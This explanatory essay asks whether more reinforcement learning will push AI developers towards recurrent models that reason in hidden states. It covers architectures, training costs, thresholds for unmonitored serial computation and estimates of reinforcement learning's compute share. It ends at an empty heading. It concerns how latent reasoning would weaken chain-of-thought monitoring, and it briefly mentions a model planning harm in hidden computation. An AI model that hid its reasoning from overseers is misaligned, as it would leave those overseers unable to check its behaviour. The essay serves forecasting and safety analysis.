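# Will more reinforcement learning push AI developers towards recurrent models that reason in hidden states?

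## How transformers and recurrent models train and generate text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Before 2017, the leading networks for language were recurrent. They processed a text in order and carried a running summary, called the hidden state, from each word to the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops the running summary and lets each position draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer has become the standard design, largely because developers can train it on all the words of a text at the same time.

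That advantage holds for text that already exists. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. The model has to write its own text, one token at a time, before it can learn from it. Some forecasters therefore expect that as reinforcement learning uses a larger share of computing power, developers will return to recurrent designs, and that the new models will reason in hidden states instead of in words people can read. The question reached the press in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but argued that people can still monitor the model's reasoning.

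"Recurrent" covers several designs, though, and they differ in exactly the properties the forecast depends on.

### Five tokens, known and unknown

If each word is one token, the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon" provides four exercises in pretraining, the long first phase of training on existing text: predict "ferry" from "The", "leaves" from "The ferry", "at" from "The ferry leaves", and "noon" from "The ferry leaves at". The exercises don't have to be done in order, because the model always receives the true earlier words from the text and doesn't need its own guess at the second word to practise guessing the third.

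A transformer takes advantage of this. It is a stack of layers, each of which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each position and computes a new set of vectors from the old one. The layers must be computed in order, but all the positions within a layer, such as those of "ferry" and "noon", can be computed at the same time. With 50 layers, the chain of sequential computations is 50 layers long whether the text has five tokens or five thousand. In *AI*, an article on the cost of running trained models, Gschwind credits the transformer's success at least partly to this fit with parallel hardware.

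During generation, the model must produce each word before it can start on the next. Given "The", it runs through all 50 layers to produce "ferry", which then becomes part of the input for the next run. Four new words take four runs, so 200 layers of computation happen one after another, compared with 50 in training. A 5,000-token answer takes 5,000 runs. Each run also uses the hardware inefficiently, because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic on a single token. The user's prompt is known text, so the model can process it in one parallel pass, which engineers call prefill.

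### Attention and the KV cache

The part of a transformer layer that connects positions to each other is attention. At each position the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "noon", the layer multiplies the query of "noon" with the keys of all five tokens, which gives five scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the five values under those weights. If "leaves" matters most for interpreting "noon", training should push its weight up. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

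softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices and d is the length of a key. One matrix product handles every position together.

Because the model receives the full sentence, it could "predict" the word after "leaves" by copying it from the input. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

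Because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when the model adds a new token. The model can store them in a KV cache and compute a query, key and value for the newest token alone. Without the cache, it would reprocess the whole text for every token it adds. The cache's memory use grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the number of layers, and each text the model generates in parallel needs its own cache. As the text gets longer, attention also has to read more stored keys and values at each step.

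### Why classic recurrent networks trained slowly

A recurrent network replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size. At each token it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the state so far and f is a learned function. After "The ferry leaves at noon" the state takes up as much memory as it did after "The", and it would take up the same after a million words. For generating text this is attractive.

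Recurrence was a serious handicap in training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the network can turn all five words into input vectors at once, but must compute h₁ before h₂, and h₂ before h₃, even though every word is known in advance. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, however many processors are available. Vaswani and colleagues compared the minimum number of sequential steps per layer, which is constant for attention and proportional to the text's length for recurrence. Developers could still train recurrent models on many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many fit, especially when the texts are long. The larger of the 2017 transformers beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation after 3.5 days of training on eight graphics processors.

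Older recurrent networks also had trouble learning from long sequences. In a recurrent network, information from "The" must pass through four updates of the state to reach "noon", while attention connects the two words in one step. Over many updates, the training signal tends to shrink towards zero or grow out of control. Badger (2026), in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation*, adds that transformers also displaced the older networks because they learned more per parameter. To compete with transformers, a new recurrent design would therefore have to fix these learning problems as well as generate text efficiently.

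### Reasoning in text

A transformer has a finite number of layers, a weakness that recurrence could in principle cure. To tell whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, a recurrent network can keep a single bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. A transformer has no such running bit, but it can combine digits into pairs in one layer, pairs into fours in the next, and so on, so a thousand digits need about ten layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) uses this example to show how much such shortcuts can achieve. Many problems have no shortcut. If each step depends on the last in an arbitrary way, each has to be computed in a higher layer than the one before, so a transformer runs out of layers when there are too many steps.

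Current models get around the limit by writing a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while reasoning, before its answer or action. Each written token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so the model can continue from a result it reached at the top. People can also inspect this text. Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, here chiefly from its chain of thought. Latent reasoning happens in the model's internal activations and leaves no such text.

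### Linear recurrence

The simplest way to make a recurrent network train in parallel is to restrict the update. Let the new state be the old state times a factor, plus a contribution from the new token:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ may depend on the token but not on the state. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) shows why this helps. Apply two steps in a row and the result is

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

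which has the same form as a single step. The computer can therefore merge steps before it knows the state they start from. For the ferry sentence, one processor merges "The" with "ferry" while another merges "leaves" with "at", and further merging gives all five states in three rounds. A thousand tokens take about ten rounds. Put a nonlinear function between the steps and the trick fails, because two steps no longer collapse into one of the same form.

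State-space models such as Mamba and linear attention models work on this principle. According to *ParaTTT* (2026), they usually cut the text into chunks, process the tokens inside each chunk together and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. Like the old networks, they have a fixed-size memory, so they have to compress the whole past into it. Many developers avoid relying on this memory alone by mixing in ordinary attention layers, which gives a hybrid model. Badger lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 and Granite 4 as examples. A hybrid's cache still grows with the text, but more slowly than a transformer's.

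Linear recurrence helps little with hidden reasoning. Mozer and colleagues cite theoretical results that most models with linear updates are no more expressive than an ordinary transformer. Some newer variants, such as RWKV-7, are more expressive and still train in parallel.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers to a token several times before producing the next one. People also call this recurrent depth, because the recurrence is through the depth of the network instead of along the text. It is the technique in the reports about Astra. Training still processes all positions in parallel, so all five words of the ferry sentence go through the first round together, then the second, and so on. More rounds require more computation, but a longer text does not add sequential steps in training.

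Looping increases memory use by default. Each round produces its own keys and values, so a model that loops four times over 24 layers needs as large a cache as a 96-layer model, as *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) points out. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) describes one way to shrink the cache. The model is trained with a randomly varying number of rounds, eight on average, so that the vectors settle towards a stable value. It can then store only the last round's keys and values. In a small test model, this kept one main part of the cache at 8 kilobytes per token, compared with 36 when storing a separate copy for every round.

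Looping allows more hidden reasoning per token, up to a limit. In training, the first round of computation for "noon" can use only what the model had computed for "at" by the end of that round. Each step in a chain of dependent steps along the text therefore still needs a later layer than the one before, and the chain still runs out of layers, though later than it would without looping.

### Token-to-token latent recurrence

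To remove the ceiling, a design has to pass information from deep layers at one position to shallow layers at the next without turning it into text. The classic recurrent network, with its nonlinear state, is the oldest such design. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a more recent one, Coconut, in which the model stops writing words for part of its reasoning and feeds its last hidden state directly back in as the next input.

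A model can also use the hidden channel while writing ordinary text. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) feeds a high layer's vector for "at" into the layers that process "noon", and the model still writes every word. In *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026), each layer instead computes its stored keys and values from its own output, so later tokens attend to more heavily processed versions of earlier ones. Both designs keep a KV cache that grows with the text, so they lack the fixed-size memory that makes recurrence look efficient for generation.

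These models do bring back the old training problem. Each position depends on a result that exists only after the previous position has gone through the network, so exact training has to process the text in order. Huang and colleagues approximate this by first computing provisional hidden vectors for the whole text in one parallel pass. The model then uses those vectors to recompute the text in two batches of alternate positions. This takes about twice the computation of normal training and covers only a few successive dependencies, whereas during generation they run the full length of the text.

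Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to train even classic nonlinear networks in parallel. They guess all the hidden states at once, replace the nonlinear updates with linear approximations around the guess, solve those by merging steps as above, and repeat. Three repetitions were enough for the networks they tested, which they scaled to 7 billion parameters. But they had to simplify the networks' internal structure to keep the amount of computation manageable, and in the worst case the method needs as many repetitions as there are tokens, which would cancel the gain.

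Mozer and colleagues think this tension is fundamental because any model that trains entirely in parallel across a text will be limited in how it can update its state. If they are right, no model can combine unlimited hidden reasoning with fully parallel pretraining.

| Design | Trains in parallel over positions? | Memory grows with length? | More unseen reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Yes | Yes | Baseline: one pass through the layers per token |
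| Linear recurrence | Yes, by merging steps | No; in hybrids yes, but more slowly | Little, in most versions |
| Looped transformer | Yes, round by round | Yes, and faster unless the rounds share a cache | Yes, up to a ceiling |
| Token-to-token latent recurrence | Only with workarounds | No in classic networks; yes in designs that keep the KV cache | Yes, with no fixed ceiling |

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

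*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a reinforcement learning system into a generator that runs the model, an environment that scores the model's work, and a trainer that changes the model's weights. The task might be, for example, to write a function that passes a set of tests.

The generator samples several complete attempts at the same task, known as rollouts. Groups of 8 or 16 are usual; four will do here. The environment runs the tests on each, and say that one attempt passes and three fail, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The next job is to work out how much better or worse each attempt did than its siblings. The most common open method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of the DeepSeekMath project and which DeepSeek later used at larger scale for its R1 reasoning model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula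 for this score, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. This happens often. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt.

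In the learning step, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the successful rollout more likely and the failures less likely, with limits on how far a single update can go. The rollouts are now finished text, so a transformer can process all their positions at once, as it did with the ferry sentence in pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore combines serial generation with parallel learning, and a design that speeds up one may slow down the other. The trainer then sends the new weights to the generator, and the cycle starts again. The trainer and generator often run at the same time, so some rollouts come partly from slightly outdated weights.

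Agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, make generation longer and more uneven. The model writes some text, calls a tool, perhaps to run a program, waits for the result to be added to the context, and then writes again. The model can process tool results through a parallel prefill because their text is already known. Training does not teach the model to produce these results, because gradients pass only through the tokens that the model wrote itself, as *TRACE* (2026) explains. The context grows at every turn, and the KV cache grows with it. *WAR* (2026) reports that the cache for a single long rollout can reach tens of gigabytes. The longest rollout in a batch can be tens of times longer than the typical one, and if the system waits for every rollout, much of the hardware sits idle until the longest one finishes.

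*PEARL* (2026) reports that rollouts took up 81.8% of the running time when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on software repair tasks, even though rollouts had four times as many processors as the training side. That figure includes time spent waiting for tools, which a change of architecture would not shorten. But in the large runs for which Chen and colleagues break down the time, the model spent most of it generating text.

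## State the argument and decide what would count as a shift

A transformer can study a finished text all at once, but it has to write one token at a time, and large reinforcement learning runs spend most of their time writing. The forecast that developers will return to recurrence builds on this. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Transformers replaced recurrent networks mainly because developers can pretrain them on every position of a text at once.
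2. In reinforcement learning a model has to generate its rollouts token by token, whatever its architecture.
3. Reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of training compute.
4. The transformer's advantage therefore applies to a shrinking part of the training bill.
5. A recurrent model can pass far more information from one step to the next than a written token holds, which should make it better at reasoning.
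6. Once that improvement is worth more than the remaining loss of efficiency, developers will switch.

Oliver Sourbut, a writer on AI safety, made this argument in a two-part series in 2026. The first part, *How did large language models get that way?*, covers the history and treats dropping the recurrent connections as the transformer's real innovation. The second, on the EA Forum, adds reinforcement learning. Sourbut argues that a model that already has to wait for events to unfold in order loses little by also carrying hidden messages from step to step. He calls this speculation. He crudely compared spending on the two kinds of training but did not do the calculations for any architecture, and he left open whether the cost would start to matter soon or much later.

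Sourbut thought the point might be new, but *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025), written at the research group Aether, already included a version of it. Neuralese here means latent reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence. The post gives six reasons to expect a shift and seven to doubt one. One of the six is the growth of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The post argues that recurrent models face no handicap in post-training comparable to the one they face in pretraining, because the training signal in post-training usually comes once per rollout instead of once per token. Developers might then accept the higher cost of pretraining a recurrent model, or pretrain a transformer and convert it afterwards.

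### How fast the advantage shrinks

Sourbut refers to Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job helps less when that part is small. A simple version shows how much work the rising share can do. Suppose a recurrent model needs s times as much hardware time as a transformer for pretraining and the same time for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes up a fraction q of the transformer's training time, switching to recurrence multiplies the total by

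(1 − q)s + q

If s = 100, a severe handicap, the switch multiplies training compute by about 99 when reinforcement learning is 1% of the total and by about 50 when it is 50%. The multiplier falls to about 2 only when reinforcement learning reaches 99%. If s = 2, roughly the compute handicap of Huang and colleagues' approximate method, the multiplier is 1.5 at 50% and 1.1 at 90%.

The extra cost falls in proportion to pretraining's share, so raising reinforcement learning from almost nothing to half the budget only halves it. That could be enough to make a design affordable if it was already close, but not if it trains a hundred times more slowly.

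The formula also overstates the case for recurrence, because it assumes that both designs are equally efficient throughout reinforcement learning. The argument implicitly assumes that training is serial because generation is. But the learning steps come after the rollouts, when the text is finished and a transformer can process it in parallel. This is true even though each rollout gets only one reward, because the trainer still has to work out, for every token the model wrote, how to change the weights to make that token more or less likely.

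To learn from a rollout, a model with token-to-token latent recurrence would have to replay it one position after another. Training the model to put useful information into its hidden state then takes a second pass back through the same chain. Today's models avoid this second pass. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) points out that gradients can't pass through the choice of a token, so training never has to send them from one run of the model back into the previous one. For a recurrent model, the learning steps therefore belong with pretraining in the formula, on the side that gets s times more expensive. How much this weakens the argument depends on how the cost of reinforcement learning is split between writing rollouts and learning from them.

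Two of the other premises are easier to accept, with some caveats. A model does have to write each rollout in order, but it can write many rollouts side by side, so the hardware can process more than one token at a time. Speed was only part of the reason transformers won out over older networks. If those networks also learned less per parameter, as Badger reports, making their slowness matter less does not make them competitive. How much reinforcement learning's share of developers' budgets will grow is an empirical question.

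### Which designs the argument is about

The whole argument applies only to token-to-token latent recurrence. Models of this kind can't be trained in parallel across tokens, a handicap that reinforcement learning is supposed to shrink, and they have the wide hidden channel that is supposed to make a switch worthwhile. Linear recurrence and looped transformers kept parallel training, so a shift towards reinforcement learning removes no obstacle for them, though linear recurrence could still gain from rollouts that take less compute.

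*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), which has the same author as the *13 Arguments* post, asks whether reinforcement learning now takes up enough of the compute for recurrent models to be worthwhile. Leaked reports describe OpenAI's Astra as a looped transformer, which can still be pretrained in parallel. Astra is therefore evidence that a leading developer will adopt a form of recurrence, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning was the reason.

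### How much a token leaves out

*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, supplies the usual figures for the claim about bandwidth. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, the choice carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

which is about the size of a single number in the 16-bit format common in training. Inside the model, each position has a residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and this holds thousands of numbers. With 5,000 of them it has room for 80,000 bits, almost 5,000 times as much as the token.

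The model retains more than the token, because later positions can still attend to the stored keys and values of earlier ones. The 16.6-bit limit applies only to the route from deep layers back to shallow ones, which a long chain of dependent steps needs.

Discarding the rest may do little harm. The *13 Arguments* post gives the counterargument that tokens divide the space of possible vectors into the bins that matter, so most of what the model discards is superfluous. The bottleneck may even help, because early layers that always receive ordinary tokens can specialise in syntax and in extracting basic features instead of having to interpret the last layer's output. Discrete tokens are also more robust to errors. A vector that is slightly off will usually still select the right token, so the error isn't carried into the next step, whereas small errors can build up in a chain of continuous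 vectors.

The post's author leans the other way, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler's point that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors turned out to be one made of tokens for the sounds humans make. That seems a fair reason to expect some improvement from a wider channel, but we can't infer from it how large the improvement would be. The bit counts measure capacity, but the argument depends on a performance gain large enough to outweigh slower training, which only experiments with trained models can show. As of 2025, the post's author thought the main attempts had not scored very well on benchmarks.

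### Counting steps without text

A forecast also needs a line that a model either crosses or doesn't. Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* drew the most widely used one, for a question about the first public AI systems that speed up AI progress thirtyfold. Roger, an AI safety researcher, says that a system primarily uses text if it meets two conditions:

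- No chain of more than 100,000 serial operations runs without passing through words, or pieces of words, that make sense to at least some human readers. The words don't have to be an honest account of the reasoning.
- The system uses at least 1 million serial operations to produce its answer, so that it really is thinking at length.

Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count. Roger counts two for the attention part of each layer and two for the rest, or about 400 for one pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Writing 10,000 tokens takes GPT-3 about 4 million operations in sequence, but never more than about 400 between one token and the next, so it counts as using text. For comparison, Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a human brain needs 100 seconds for 100,000 steps.

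This limit is generous, since a model as deep as GPT-3 could loop through all its layers 250 times per token and stay within it. The *13 Arguments* post therefore lowers the limit to 10,000. At the post's count of five operations per layer, Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, performs 470 per pass, so about 21 loops would reach the lower limit.

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits like these give false comfort. He expected developers of looped models to argue that the model still writes a token every so often and that the computation in between is too shallow to be dangerous. Experts in circuit complexity, the field that studies what a network of simple operations can compute at a given depth, told him that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post on Astra applies this objection to Roger's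 criterion, and its author finds it plausible. The author takes Irving to mean hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred operations per token.

Irving's objection is a good reason not to treat 10,000 operations as a safety limit, because a model might plan something harmful in far fewer. It matters less if the aim is to detect a change of architecture. An ordinary transformer whose text stays readable would need 2,000 layers, at five operations each, to reach 10,000, so a model that reached that number would almost certainly have a different design.

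Redwood Research offers a more exact measure. It breaks the model's computation into small gates, each of which combines two 32-bit values into one, and finds the longest path through them that avoids readable text. For a standard transformer the result is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17)

where w is the length of the residual vector, n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 8,600. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. These figures aren't comparable with Roger's, because a matrix multiplication that he counts as one operation is a whole cascade of additions in Redwood's count.

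On this measure, looping the full stack k times multiplies the depth by k, and 1,000 Coconut-style hidden thoughts multiply it by 1,000. Linear recurrence increases it only moderately, since merging steps in parallel can produce the same result. Roger's wording is less clear about whether each update to a linear-recurrence layer's state counts as a heavy operation. If it does, an ordinary hybrid model reading a 100,000-token document might already be over the limit, because the state passes through all those tokens without ever becoming text.

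### One model, several verdicts

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* (2026) argues against drawing the line at a number. Its author points out that nobody has agreed on one and that the leading developers don't publish how many layers their models have. The author would rather count any recurrence that bypasses natural language. That rule is simpler to apply, but it treats nearly identical models differently. Running 32 layers twice would count as a shift, while running 64 layers once would not. The rule is also so broad that developers have already built models that meet it. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model, runs the same stack of 22 layers twice.

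The prediction site Manifold has questions that use incompatible rules. One Manifold question, on when a state-of-the-art model will reason in latent space, counts any model that uses the same weights again on a hidden vector before it writes a word. A second Manifold question, on whether such a model will be trained to think in neuralese by the end of 2030, depends on whether humans can follow the model's thinking. Applied to the same models, these rules and the two limits on serial operations give different answers:

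| Model | Reuses weights on hidden vectors | Over 10,000 operations | Over 100,000 operations | Humans can't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, if it loops a few times | Yes | No | No | Probably no |
| A 100-layer stack looped 30 times | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what it still writes |
| An ordinary transformer whose long chain of thought has become gibberish | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3's depth with 1,000 hidden thoughts in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |

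The answers for Astra are based on Pachocki's statement, quoted in the post about it, that the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Someone who bet on "recurrence" could claim to have won in September 2026, while someone who bet against "neuralese" could say nothing had happened yet.

Under Roger's criterion, only words that make sense to some human readers interrupt a chain of operations, so the transformer that writes gibberish crosses both limits with no change of architecture. At about 400 operations per token, it would pass 10,000 operations after about 25 tokens and 100,000 after about 250.

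Developers can also train a model to think in new tokens that have no human meaning, and definitions differ on whether this counts as hidden reasoning. Redwood Research counts every step of such thinking as hidden. The rules of Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* exclude it because the recurrence still goes through token IDs. Manifold's rule is better for a forecast about training costs, because once the model has written the invented tokens, a transformer can learn from them in parallel like any other text, even if people can't read them.

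### Three forecasts

The vague question therefore becomes three, one for each kind of recurrence. The answer to each is yes if, by 31 December 2028, at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google uses that kind of recurrence in the most capable model it offers to the general public. Counting other developers would already settle the first question, since open hybrid models such as Kimi Linear exist.

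| Kind of recurrence | What counts as a shift | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrence | At least half of the layers that connect positions use linear recurrence instead of attention | The developer's description of the layers |
| Looped transformer | The model can perform 10,000 heavy serial operations before it writes a token, about 25 loops at GPT-3's depth | Number of layers times number of loops, or a published depth |
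| Token-to-token latent recurrence | A nonlinear hidden state or continuous thought passes from deep layers at one position to shallow layers at the next, in chains of at least 10,000 heavy operations | The developer's description of what passes between positions, and for how many steps |

The last of these should count even if the model also writes ordinary words. Redwood Research treats such models the same way, because they have a long hidden path with or without the text. Roger's figure of 100,000 operations can serve as a stricter version of the same forecast, for a model that does most of its thinking in hidden states.

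Looped models should be judged by the highest number of loops available to users. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in the post on Astra, worries that the number of loops may be low for now but easy to raise later. If a model could run more loops but nobody can use it that way, that is a warning sign but does not yet count as a shift.

A shift will be hard to verify because the leading developers keep their architectures secret. For Astra, a leak and a rough statement about depth are public, but the number of loops is not. A reasonable rule is to accept either a statement from the developer or two independent reports that the developer does not dispute, and otherwise to record the outcome as unknown, since counting silence as a no would treat secrecy as evidence for the transformer.

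Even if the answer is yes, we would also need to know why the developer switched. Hybrid models are cheaper to run on long texts, so even a company that does no reinforcement learning has good reason to adopt them. A switch supports the argument only if the developer chose the design for its reinforcement learning rollouts. The clearest sign would be a developer pretraining a model as an ordinary transformer and adding the hidden channel when reinforcement learning begins. Sourbut suggests this arrangement might give developers the benefits of both designs.

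## Estimate the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

The case for recurrence depends on q, the fraction of a transformer's training time that goes to reinforcement learning. Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate q from remarks, charts and published recipes. Some of these give reinforcement learning's share of arithmetic operations, some its share of the hours used on accelerators (the chips that do the training), and some its share of spending. For a single model, the share of hours can easily be twice the share of operations.

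### Counting operations

A standard rule is that training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this rule for mid-training, a phase of further training on selected text before reinforcement learning. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P is the number of active parameters. Running the model forwards takes two of the six operations per parameter, and computing gradients takes the other four. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate each token, which takes another two operations per parameter, so generating a token and then training on it takes about 8P operations.

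*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) gives enough detail to try this. Its model, SU-01, has about 3 billion active parameters. Reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, which makes 204,800 rollouts. None could be longer than 160,000 tokens, so the model wrote at most 33 billion tokens, at a cost of no more than

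8 × 3 billion × 33 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

The true amount of compute is probably well below this, since few rollouts are likely to reach the limit. According to the same paper, DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning after 943.7 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Calculating reinforcement learning's share of compute from those figures would also require the number and length of the rollouts.

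The rule also leaves out rollouts that never reach the learning step. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the system started more rollouts than it needed and threw away 60% of them. If the discarded rollouts were as long as the rest, the compute needed to generate each useful token rises from 2P to 5P. Scoring can also take a lot of hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of European models, reports 32 extra processors that ran a judge model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, regulators' counts often leave out reward models, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

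### From operations to hours and money

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that it achieves in practice. It is lower in reinforcement learning, mainly because of the memory fetches that slow down generation. If reinforcement learning takes a share r of the operations, and utilisation is u₁ in pretraining and u₂ in reinforcement learning, its share of the hours is

(r / u₂) / (r / u₂ + (1 − r) / u₁)

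Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ operations, 80% of them in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip. At an illustrative utilisation of 30% in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, pretraining takes 7.5 million chip-hours and reinforcement learning takes 5.6 million. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 43% of the chip-hours, though it performs only 20% of the operations.

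At $2 per chip-hour, the two phases cost $15 million and $11 million, and reinforcement learning's share of the money is also 43%. Reinforcement learning has extra costs, such as judge models and the sandboxes (isolated computers) where the model runs its code. If these add 20% to the cost of each chip-hour of reinforcement learning, its share rises to 47%.

The result is sensitive to the utilisation figures, which can differ even within one source. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If we take the geometric mean of each range, a reinforcement learning operation uses 2.3 times as many chip-hours as a pretraining operation under the main-text figures, and 7.2 times as many under the appendix figures. If reinforcement learning makes up 20% of operations, its share of chip-hours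 is then 36% or 64%, respectively.

Few measurements exist to settle this. Chen and colleagues measured 10.5% utilization in the learning steps of one large run, even though those steps run in parallel. *Thomson* reports 85% for continued pretraining and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning, with wide margins of error. No large training run gets near 85% of peak arithmetic, so these figures are probably measures of how busy the chips were, but they too are lower for reinforcement learning. A ratio of about three between utilization in pretraining and in reinforcement learning seems a reasonable middle estimate.

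The relevant measure for q is hours. A forecaster who treats a share of operations as a share of time will underestimate how much reinforcement learning has already reduced the transformer's advantage.

### What developers have disclosed

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's piece on compute-based policies, so reinforcement learning took at most a tenth. OpenAI said it scaled up reinforcement learning about tenfold from o1, its first reasoning model (2024), to o3, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) judges that it was still a small fraction of the training cost of both.

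Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on whether it is calculated for one model or for all the models built on the same base. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If a base model took 90 units of compute and three separate reinforcement learning runs on it took 10, 20 and 40, reinforcement learning would make up 31% of the compute for the third model (40 of 130) but 44% of the compute for all three (70 of 160).

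DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was built on DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). DeepSeek put the additional training for R1, including an experimental precursor called R1-Zero, at about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the combined total. If the GPUs performed a third as many operations per hour in this additional training as in V3's, its share of the operations would be less than 2%.

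Six months later, xAI's announcement of Grok 4 implied that the company had used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. It's unclear whether xAI was counting operations or hours. If post-training used half of the operations, it took about 75% of the hours, but if it took half of the hours, it used only 25% of the operations. In December 2025, DeepSeek said that the post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, or at least 9% of the total. That budget covers distillation as well as reinforcement learning.

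The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and builds on open-weight models that other companies have pretrained. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, relays that for Composer 1.5, in early 2026, Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, a chart showed Cursor's share at 85%, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. The rest was split evenly between Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its successor K2.5.

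We can turn those percentages into rough totals. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chart counts operations and this is 7.5% of the total for Composer 2.5, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵ and Cursor's part is about 3.4 × 10²⁵.

Not all of that is reinforcement learning. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company continued pretraining the base model before it began large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer is also a specialised model built on another developer's base model. A company that pretrains its own general-purpose frontier model uses much more compute in total, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would be a smaller share.

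| Model | Share of compute | What the figure counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 (2024–25) | Small | Reinforcement learning | Outside judgement |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5% of hours | All training added to V3, with R1-Zero | Calculated from disclosed hours |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 50%, unit unclear | All post-training | Implied by xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | At least 9% of cost | All post-training | Disclosed |
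| Composer 1.5 (early 2026) | Over 50% | All post-training | Disclosed, relayed second-hand |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | Up to 75% | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | Disclosed, relayed second-hand |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Up to 85% | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | Read from Cursor's chart |

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

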